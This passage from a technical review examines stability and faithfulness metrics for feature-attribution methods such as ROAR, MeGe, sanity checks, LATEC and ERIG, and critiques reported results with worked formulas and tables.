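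However, both the inputs and the model change at every step, so a shift in the ranking may be correct. In the loan records with a duplicate, savings have no influence while the model uses income but become the most important entry once income is removed, and a faithful method must show that jump. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret large shifts as a sign that the attribution method is not robust to redundancy, but the shifts are at least as much a sign of redundancy in the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them, reflect each model faithfully and also keep the ranking stable when the model is retrained.

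Salih and colleagues also use the successive rankings to build a new one, which favours features that reach the top soon after others are removed. The new ranking's Kendall correlation with the known size of the sex differences was 0.61, compared with 0.38 for plain SHAP. This is evidence that the new ranking matches the biology, but a particular classifier may not have used that biology.

### Other things called ROAR

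ROAR also stands for RObust Algorithmic Recourse, an algorithm for advising applicants refused a loan, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). It checks its advice against the most damaging change, within set limits, that the lender might make to its model. It does not remove features or produce attributions. Mishra and colleagues' survey of robustness and *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) both use the name in this sense.

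*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* merges two different measures under the name "Stability Ratio (ROAR)". Its formula for the stability ratio is a version of the local Lipschitz estimate, restricted to inputs with the same predicted class, and needs no retraining. However, its comparison table lists the ratio as requiring retraining, which is true only of ROAR, and cites the same source for the ratio as for KAR.

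*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) runs ROAR on CIFAR-10 "to further validate the robustness" of its method. With half the pixels deleted, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, further than with any rival method. This is evidence that the method finds informative pixels, but the word "robustness" could also suggest that its maps are stable, which the result does not show.

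## Tests that change the model, the random seed or the settings

ROAR retrains a model on altered pictures to find out how much information the pictures still hold. Retraining can also test stability if the experimenter keeps the input the same and compares its attributions across different models.

### Models trained on different parts of the data

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, borrowed an idea from learning theory, in which a training algorithm is stable if removing one example barely changes the resulting model. They split a dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each on all the parts but one, so every image was unseen by exactly one network. For each image, the test measures the distance $\delta$ between that network's attribution and those of the other four. Every comparison includes the network that never saw the image because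 two networks that had both memorised it might agree for that reason alone.

Let $S^=$ hold the distances for pairs of networks that both classify the image correctly, and $S^{\neq}$ those for pairs in which only one does. Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses the first set:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\text{mean of }S^=}.$$

A constant map would score a perfect 1. Relative consistency (ReCo) guards against this by asking whether attributions differ more when the predictions do. It looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two sets. With $S$ for all the distances together,

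$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_{\gamma}\left[\frac{|\{\delta\in S^=:\delta\le\gamma\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta\le\gamma\}|}+\frac{|\{\delta\in S^{\neq}:\delta>\gamma\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta>\gamma\}|}-1\right].$$

As written, this formula can give a high score because of a single pair. Suppose 80 pairs agree, 20 disagree and their distances are thoroughly mixed. If the largest distance comes from a disagreeing pair, a threshold just below it gives 80/99 + 1 − 1, or 0.81. Dividing by the size of each set instead would avoid this problem, and published scores as low as 0.02 suggest that the code may do so.

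The distance was one minus the absolute value of Spearman's rho, so a completely reversed ranking counted as no change. This distance cannot exceed 1, so MeGe cannot fall below 0.5. But Fel and colleagues report 0.40 for the plain gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, so they must have used another distance or scaling for those scores.

Scores on both measures fell for every attribution method when Fel and colleagues added noise to the weights of up to 30 percent of the layers, or trained on data with up to 30 percent wrong labels. A faithfulness score hardly changed, which is the right behavior because an attribution can describe a bad model accurately.

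They also compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. These are the ReCo scores on CIFAR-10, where all the networks had an accuracy of about 78 percent:

| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
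| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

SmoothGrad ranks near the bottom on one architecture and at the top on the other, so a ranking from one kind of network is a poor guide to the ranking on another. MeGe also gives better scores to methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, because both maps being compared contain the same input image.

A low MeGe may come from differences in how the five models reach their predictions rather than from a flaw in the attribution method. The maps also aren't necessarily useful when MeGe is high. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution methods helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones.

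### A new seed, or one training example fewer

Two classifiers can agree on every label and still have unrelated gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this by construction in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. For example, if a classifier labels $x$ positive above 0 and negative below it, we can take any wavy function with values between −1 and 1, add 2 to it where $x$ is positive and subtract 2 where $x$ is negative. The new function gives the same labels, but it has the slope of the wavy function everywhere except at a steep join around 0. The theorem guarantees only that the labels match, so the two models may differ in confidence.

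To see how much this happens in practice, they trained hundreds of small networks per dataset, changing either the random seed or a single training example. They compared plain gradients for the same input across models and, as a baseline, for different inputs within one model. The table gives the average fraction of the top five features that the compared gradients have in common, with the baseline taken from the seed experiment.

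| Dataset | Different inputs, same model | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On the seizure data, changing the seed altered the top five features as much as switching to a different recording did. Changed predictions cannot explain much of that, because only 6 percent of the test cases got different labels from any two models. On German Credit, 57 percent did, so some of the instability there may be justified by changes in the predictions.

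The baseline also changes the interpretation of the other rows. The overlap of 0.76 on Taiwanese Credit is only 0.21 above the 0.55 overlap between two unrelated customers. For clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), the two measures give opposite results. Two seeds shared 26 percent of the top five pixels for the same picture and none for different pictures, but the structural similarity was lower for the same picture (0.25) than for different ones (0.50).

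Black and colleagues reduce the variation by averaging the attributions of several models, which roughly doubled agreement. Their selective ensemble also abstains from predicting when the models' vote is not statistically significant. With five models it always abstains, since even a unanimous vote has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. With ten or more, no two ensembles contradicted each other in the experiments. The averaged attribution explains the ensemble rather than any one member. These networks are old, but the theorem does not depend on their size.

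### Chest X-rays: which architecture looks stable

A retraining test measures a model and an attribution method together, so its result should not be credited to the model alone. Elangovan and Ting (2026) make this argument in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, using three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, which unfroze all its layers, and used only the 2,430 test images that every network classified correctly at both stages.

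The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of highlighted pixels. The study used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location separately, and Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to weight whole feature maps.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Pearson correlation, LayerCAM | Pearson correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
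| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

By IoU, the top two networks swap places when the method changes. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet is last with both methods. By correlation, ResNet is first with both methods, so here the choice of measure matters more than the choice of method.

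The swap is also less solid than it looks, because the averages give rare diseases more weight. Tuberculosis makes up 4 percent of the test images but 53 percent of the score. When each category is scored separately, the leading model changes between the two methods only for pneumonia. With both methods, InceptionV3 leads on tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet leads on normal lungs and COVID-19. In a paired test in the appendix, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is only 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting describe as negligible.

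There is still a case for naming the attribution method. InceptionV3's IoU for COVID-19 was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, on the same images and the same two versions of the network. A manufacturer that reported only the better figure would give a false impression, and Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require submissions to name the method. But fine-tuning is meant to change a network, so a large change in its maps may only reflect what the network learned.

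### Seeds and settings of the method

A method can produce different attributions for the same model and input. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 ImageNet pictures. LIME's maps often changed when only the random seed was different.

Some settings change what an attribution map measures. The sliding-patch method, a form of occlusion, moves a square across the picture. On a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because the rest of the ball was still visible. On a ball 19 pixels wide, larger squares produced a highlighted area larger than the ball. Each map shows the effect of hiding a different amount of the picture, so a large distance between them does not mean that either is wrong. The choice of size becomes a problem when a user picks one arbitrarily and treats its map as the only explanation.

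Two maps can be a small distance apart and still differ in ways that matter in practice. Changing the size of a 53-pixel square by one pixel left the structural similarity close to 1, but the error in locating the object varied by about 10 percent of its average for the ordinary classifiers.

Bansal and colleagues also compared how much different settings affect the insertion score. For LIME, changing the number of image segments varied the score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. That ratio is based on scores averaged over the whole dataset, and averaging largely cancels seed noise. If the noise is independent between images, averaging over 1,735 of them shrinks it about 42-fold, so the ratio for a single image could be as low as 3.

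Adversarially trained classifiers gave steadier maps for SmoothGrad and other gradient-based methods, but not consistently for LIME or sliding patches. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these classifiers resist changes to single pixels but not to whole regions. They also found that as SmoothGrad averaged more samples, the map for an ordinary ResNet grew more similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained one, with structural similarity rising from 0.52 to 0.74 in one example. Smoothing can therefore make two different models appear to classify images in the same way.

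### Comparing distributions of scores

The usual way to test a randomised method is to repeat it and count identical results, or to compute the variance of each feature's score, as DFKI describes. Variance alone does not tell a reader whether the ranking is safe, because that also depends on the gaps between features. The separability measure of Conti and colleagues combines the two. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of two features' scores over many runs, their distance is

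$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, this becomes

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Conti and colleagues set their threshold for a reliable ranking at $d=0.9$, which works out as a gap of 2.67 standard deviations. If the two scores vary independently, a single run then puts the features in the wrong order about 3 percent of the time.

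They ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets, and compared how many top features each could reliably rank. These are the results for a random forest:

| Dataset | SHAP ranks more features reliably | Tie | LIME ranks more features reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mobile | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Heart | 64% | 10% | 26% |

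SHAP had perfect results on two datasets because it used so many samples that its scores were practically identical in every run. In that case, $d$ is 1 for any two unequal scores, however close. Hwang and colleagues had found that SHAP's top features changed between runs, but they redrew the background data each time. SHAP's stability can therefore depend on which source of randomness is tested.

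The measure can also be too strict, because it treats each feature's distribution separately. Suppose two features' scores rise and fall together by 0.1 between runs, and the first is always 0.01 higher. Their distributions overlap almost completely, yet their order never changes. Counting how often each pair of features swaps order between runs would show that the order is stable.

### Weight randomisation

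A small distance was at least a hopeful sign in every test so far, but it is a bad sign in the test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the resulting maps with the original. This wipes out what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on it.

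The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods produce maps much like those of an edge detector, which uses no model. Part of this resemblance comes from the architecture. In a simple network with one randomly chosen filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern is different at edges than in flat areas.

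For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when it was computed on absolute values, but with signed values it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The difference arises because the absolute map mostly shows the picture. For example, if a picture has pixel values (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), gradients of (1, −1, 1) give the attribution (0.9, −0.5, 0.1), and gradients of (−1, 1, 1) give (−0.9, 0.5, 0.1). Spearman's rho between these attributions is 1 for the absolute values and −1 for the signed ones.

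Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

In later work, Binder and colleagues accept that a good attribution should depend on the model's weights but argue that a method can fail the test for other reasons. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives the choice of images as one reason, because when an image has only one object, a good map and an edge map highlight much the same area. The paper instead used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed, since it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map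 for a random one.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image model and found more similarity by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation, so the choice of measure still affects how clearly a method passes.

### The same number can be good or bad

A rank correlation of 0.9 between two maps means little until the reader knows what changed between them.

| What changed | If the maps stay similar | If the maps differ |
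|---|---|---|
| The method's random seed | The method used enough samples | Sampling noise affects the map |
| A setting, such as patch size | The conclusion does not hinge on that setting | The choice was arbitrary, or the settings ask different questions |
| The model, by retraining | The models reason alike, or the method hides their differences | The models reason differently, or the method is unstable |
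| The weights, to random values | The map may not depend on what the model learned | The map depends on the weights, or is noise |

A worthless method that returns fresh random scores every time easily passes the weight randomisation test in the last row, just as a constant map passes every stability test. Neither method can pass both kinds of test, so it makes sense to run the two with the same measure and look at the gap between the results. A method with a correlation of 0.95 between seeds and 0.05 after randomisation is far more informative than one with 0.98 and 0.90, though the second is more stable.

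## Studies that compare the metrics with one another

Running a stability test and a randomisation test with the same measure helps only if the measure can be trusted. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so researchers test metrics indirectly, by checking whether a metric agrees with others meant to measure the same thing, produces repeatable results, and gives bad scores to deliberately useless explanations.

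Metrics can agree because they share a flaw, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they are accurate. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues found a likely example with LATEC, their benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. On images, its three complexity metrics, which measure how concise a map is, agreed almost perfectly, but they ranked Grad-CAM's compact maps only 11th to 13th for conciseness. All three treat each pixel separately, so they score a solid patch of 1,000 pixels as more complex than 100 pixels scattered over the picture.

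### Deliberately useless explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to nine real explainability methods and three dummies: random noise, a Sobel edge filter and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

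The rank a dummy map should get depends on the metric. A fixed spot should be the most stable map, and it ranked first on both max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. Random noise did well in the weight randomisation test, as expected.

The Sobel filter scored among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate. Stassin and colleagues consider this a failure of the metric, because noise creates new edges for the filter to detect. They therefore prefer the sensitivity metrics, on which the filter scored poorly. But a Sobel map can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the image, so its good Lipschitz score may be correct.

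Faithfulness metrics should rank all three dummies last, but none did so consistently. Pixel flipping, which deletes the top-ranked pixels without retraining, ranked random noise well on ResNet-50. Another metric ranked the fixed spot first on one dataset and last on the other. The rankings also depended on the colour that replaced deleted pixels. For some metrics, Kendall's tau between the rankings with two different colours was below 0.2.

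A metric can also give higher scores to methods that work the way it does. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output. Their faithfulness metric does much the same, and feature ablation's average scores on it ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP.

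These results weaken the usual safeguard against constant maps, which is to report a faithfulness score alongside the stability score. The safeguard is more convincing if the experimenter also shows that a dummy map fails the same faithfulness test.

### Repeatability from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their reliability tests from psychology, where several raters assess the same people. In their version, each image is a rater that ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

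$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0.

With only two methods and many images, alpha equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the more frequent winner wins. If one method wins on 75 percent of images, alpha is 0.25. To reach 0.65, the customary minimum for reliability, it would have to win on about 90 percent.

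The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one small network, four explanation methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. For a metric that correlates each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

A low alpha means that the method with the best average may well not give the best explanation of an individual image. It does not invalidate an average over 10,000 images, and the averages in this experiment were very precise.

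Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different faithfulness metrics agree about the same maps. One test deletes the most important pixels first, and another deletes the least important first. If a map is good, the model's output should drop a lot in the first test and only a little in the second. For SHAP maps, the drops in the two tests had a correlation of 0.77, so maps that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. A likely reason is that the output for some images drops sharply whichever pixels are deleted, in which case both tests partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

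Stability scores could have a similar problem if some images lie close to a kink in the model. Tomsett and colleagues tested only faithfulness metrics, but alpha would be easy to compute for max-sensitivity because it already gives a score for every image.

### Repeatability across models and datasets

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, built the Meta-Rank benchmark to test whether a ranking of attribution methods holds for other models and data. They ranked eight methods by deletion tests without retraining, in 26 test cases drawn from six networks, four datasets and two deletion orders.

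Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if Spearman's rho was above 0.8. The correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none of the 9 comparisons between the two deletion orders. Rankings were much more consistent between training stages of one network.

ROAD did no better, although Rong and colleagues had reported that its way of filling in deleted pixels makes the two deletion orders give similar rankings. Duan and colleagues tested it with both orders on aerial photographs with one network and on food photographs with another. No two of the four rankings were strongly correlated, even when only the deletion order differed. The test is small and its threshold is strict, since swapping the first and fourth of eight methods is enough to lower rho to 0.79. It still shows that ROAD's consistency does not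 extend to every network and dataset.

Meta-Rank combines the 26 rankings into one score per method, based on how often each method beats the others. Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. This gap of 0.25 corresponds to Gradient × input winning about 56 percent of the cases, so the two are nearly tied.

Klein and colleagues' results in LATEC differ from those in Meta-Rank. Rankings in LATEC typically carried over well between datasets and networks, with exceptions such as the Grad-CAM family. The choice of methods may explain part of the difference. LATEC includes methods that did badly almost everywhere, such as LIME on images, and their consistently low positions make the rankings more stable. Most of the methods in Meta-Rank are closely related gradient-based methods.

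Inconsistent rankings don't always come from a flaw in the metric, because a method can work better on one kind of network than on another, as SmoothGrad's ReCo scores suggested.

### The trade-off between stability and faithfulness

Many methods have a setting that smooths their maps. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) analyses one such setting, the noise level $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad. The paper's stability error measures how much a map can depend on a single training example. Its fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient.

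The function $\max(0,x)$ shows the trade-off. Suppose the kink is at 0 in one model and at 0.02 in a retrained model. At the input 0.01, the plain gradient is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Difference between the two models' attributions | Distance from the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

For deep networks, Ye and Farnia prove an upper bound on the stability error that shrinks as $\sigma$ grows and an upper bound on the fidelity error that grows in proportion to $\sigma$. The errors could behave differently from their bounds, but experiments on standard image datasets showed the same trade-off.

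Fidelity in this sense differs from faithfulness to the model. The plain gradient describes only infinitesimal changes to the input, so a smoothed map can be a better guide to larger ones. This is why moderate smoothing could improve both max-sensitivity and infidelity in the study by Yeh and colleagues. Ye and Farnia suggest that fidelity is more important for debugging a misclassification, and stability for discovering patterns in the data.

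Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, describe a related trade-off. They explain every output of the model for one input, scale each attribution to sum to 1, and put the attributions side by side as the columns of a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of this matrix describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. A noisy map has large positive and negative scores that cancel in the sum, which makes $\sigma_1$ large, so they use $1/\sigma_1$ as a measure of stability. If every class gets the same map, all the other singular values are zero. They therefore measure sensitivity to the class by the length of the whole list of singular values, and multiply the two:

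$$\mathrm{SSM}=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}}{\sigma_1}.$$

A uniform map is very stable by this definition, but its combined score is 1, the lowest possible. Maeß and colleagues postulate a "sweet spot" between noisy and insensitive explanations, which users can reach by adjusting SmoothGrad's noise level or the corresponding setting in layer-wise relevance propagation. On MNIST and ImageNet, they found that pixel flipping and entropy each captured part of the trade-off.

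The combined score does not depend on the overall size of the singular values, so it can rate noisy maps as highly as clean ones. With two classes and four features, the clean maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) score 1.41, the maximum for two classes. The maps (3, −2, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −2, 3) get the same score, although they could easily be noise. The largest singular value separates the two pairs, at 0.71 for the clean pair and 3.87 for the other, so it is safer to report the two parts of the score separately.

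This work also uses "stability" in an unusual sense, to describe the noise in the maps for one input, with no comparison to a perturbed copy.

### Average and maximum change

Stassin and colleagues treated two metrics as potentially redundant if Kendall's tau between their rankings was above 0.9. Tau between max-sensitivity and average sensitivity was 0.91 and 1.0 on the two ImageNet networks and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. The 12 methods form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means the two rankings differed on only about three of them.

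The dummies make this agreement look slightly stronger than it is. If both metrics rank the fixed spot first and random noise last, they automatically agree on 21 of the 66 pairs. But three disagreements among the other 45 pairs would still give a tau of 0.87 for those pairs.

This redundancy depends on sampling image perturbations at random. Most random perturbations of an image change its attribution by a similar amount, so the largest of ten changes is not far above their mean. A targeted attack can produce a much larger change.

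Tabular data may be different. Pereira and colleagues sorted their results into 20 groups by the models' performance and by whether the models had all classified the examples correctly or all misclassified them. LIME was the most stable method in all 20 groups by max-sensitivity, but in only ten by average sensitivity. Feature ablation was the most stable in the other ten. Two of the three kinds of model were built from decision trees, whose output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Most small perturbations therefore leave feature ablation's scores unchanged, but a few change them a lot.

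The size of this disagreement is uncertain, because the two metrics cannot have used the same perturbations. The largest of 20 changes can be at most 20 times their mean, but in one group feature ablation had a max-sensitivity of 12.8, which is 48 times its average sensitivity of 0.268. Some of LIME's maxima were also lower than its averages.

### Raw and relative change

LATEC is the broadest comparison of stability metrics. Klein and colleagues used three datasets and three networks for each of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which gave 7,560 combinations of data, network, explanation method and metric. Six of the metrics measure robustness: max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate, the three relative stability measures and Continuity, which measures the strongest variation in an explanation when the input changes.

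The table shows Spearman's rho between the published rankings of the methods.

| Metrics compared | Images | Scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The three relative measures (lowest of the three pairs) | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Max-sensitivity and relative input stability | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| Max-sensitivity and Continuity | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.10 |

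The six metrics fall into three groups, with little agreement between them. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked first by max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate but 11th or 12th by the relative measures. Expected Gradients, another name for GradientSHAP, ranked first by all three relative measures and seventh by max-sensitivity.

Klein and colleagues summarise robustness by averaging a method's six ranks, which counts relative stability three times. If each group of metrics counted once, Expected Gradients would still come first on images. Raw attention, which takes importance directly from a transformer's attention weights, would fall from joint third to eighth.

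They also tested whether the metrics in a family agree more closely on a method's rank than random ranks would. On images, the robustness metrics did so in only 40 percent of cases. The metrics always met this standard for Kernel SHAP, which ranked close to last on five of the six, and never for gradient × input or DeepLIFT.

The newest study shows how much the size of the scores contributes to these differences. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called ERIG. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a reference image to the real one. At each step it divides the change in the model's output among the features, with weights

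$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. A larger $\tau$ spreads the weights more evenly, and they recommend $\tau=3$.

They also propose measuring the noise in a single map, which needs less computation than stability tests because those require a new attribution for every perturbed copy of the image. A small filter detects abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and the score is $-\log_{10}$ of the estimated noise variance, so a higher score means a cleaner map. A second version estimates the noise from patches of the map. Myana and colleagues compared both versions with the stability metrics across six methods and six ImageNet networks. In this table, a positive rho means that cleaner maps tended to be more stable.

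| Stability metric | Rho with the noise scores, all methods | Rho without ERIG |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 0.91–0.92 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.92–0.93 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Relative input stability | 0.52–0.55 | 0.17–0.23 |

The noise scores, max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate all depend on the scale of the map. Doubling every attribution score lowers the noise score by 0.6. Relative input stability is the only one of the three stability metrics that removes the effect of scale, and Myana and colleagues say this is consistent with its weaker correlation. Much of the strong agreement may therefore come from some methods producing smaller scores. Noise also differs from instability, since a map that stays the same when the input changes can still be noisy.

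In their results for ResNet101, max-sensitivity is about 22.4 times the Lipschitz estimate for almost every method, which makes the two metrics hard to tell apart. The Lipschitz estimate divides by the length of the perturbation. Random perturbations of 150,528 input values all have nearly the same length, so this division does little more than change the units.

ERIG's results depend heavily on the metric. On ResNet101, its max-sensitivity was 0.000086, more than 100 times better than the next-best method's 0.0100. By relative input stability, it led by a factor of about 12 (1.07 against 12.5). On a vision transformer trained on pictures of pets, ERIG was the most stable of six methods by max-sensitivity but the least stable by relative input stability.

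Even the relative measure may overstate this method's stability. If the squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, every pixel gets nearly the same weight, so the map is a large constant plus a faint pattern. The constant increases the map's norm, which makes the relative change look smaller. The study's faithfulness tests use only the order of the pixels, and its localisation test rescales each map to between 0 and 1, so neither would detect a large constant. Subtracting each map's mean before measuring stability would show how stable the pattern itself is.

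Myana and colleagues then attacked ERIG, Integrated Gradients and IDGI, a method that weights features by their squared gradients. The attack ran for 100 steps from each of three starting points and kept the predicted class unchanged. On ResNet101, the largest changes in L2 distance were 0.00013 for ERIG, 0.033 for IDGI and 2.04 for Integrated Gradients. ERIG also had the smallest raw and relative changes on the other five networks.

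The attack did affect the comparison between the other two methods. Measured by relative change, IDGI was more stable than Integrated Gradients on all six networks under random noise, but on only three under attack. The adversarial scores are not true worst cases, because for Integrated Gradients on one network the relative score was 65.5 under attack and 134 under random noise. This may be partly because the attack maximised the angle between the maps, while the score used L2 distance.

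For images with random noise, max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate are largely redundant, so one of them is enough. The same is true of the three relative stability measures. Adding a relative measure or an attack to a raw measure does provide new information. On tabular data, reporting the maximum as well as the average probably does too. Continuity also ranks methods differently, but that alone does not show that its ranking is useful. None of these studies compared top-k intersection or rank correlation with the other stability metrics, so the evidence for reporting them separately comes from other experiments, such as the R2ET attacks.
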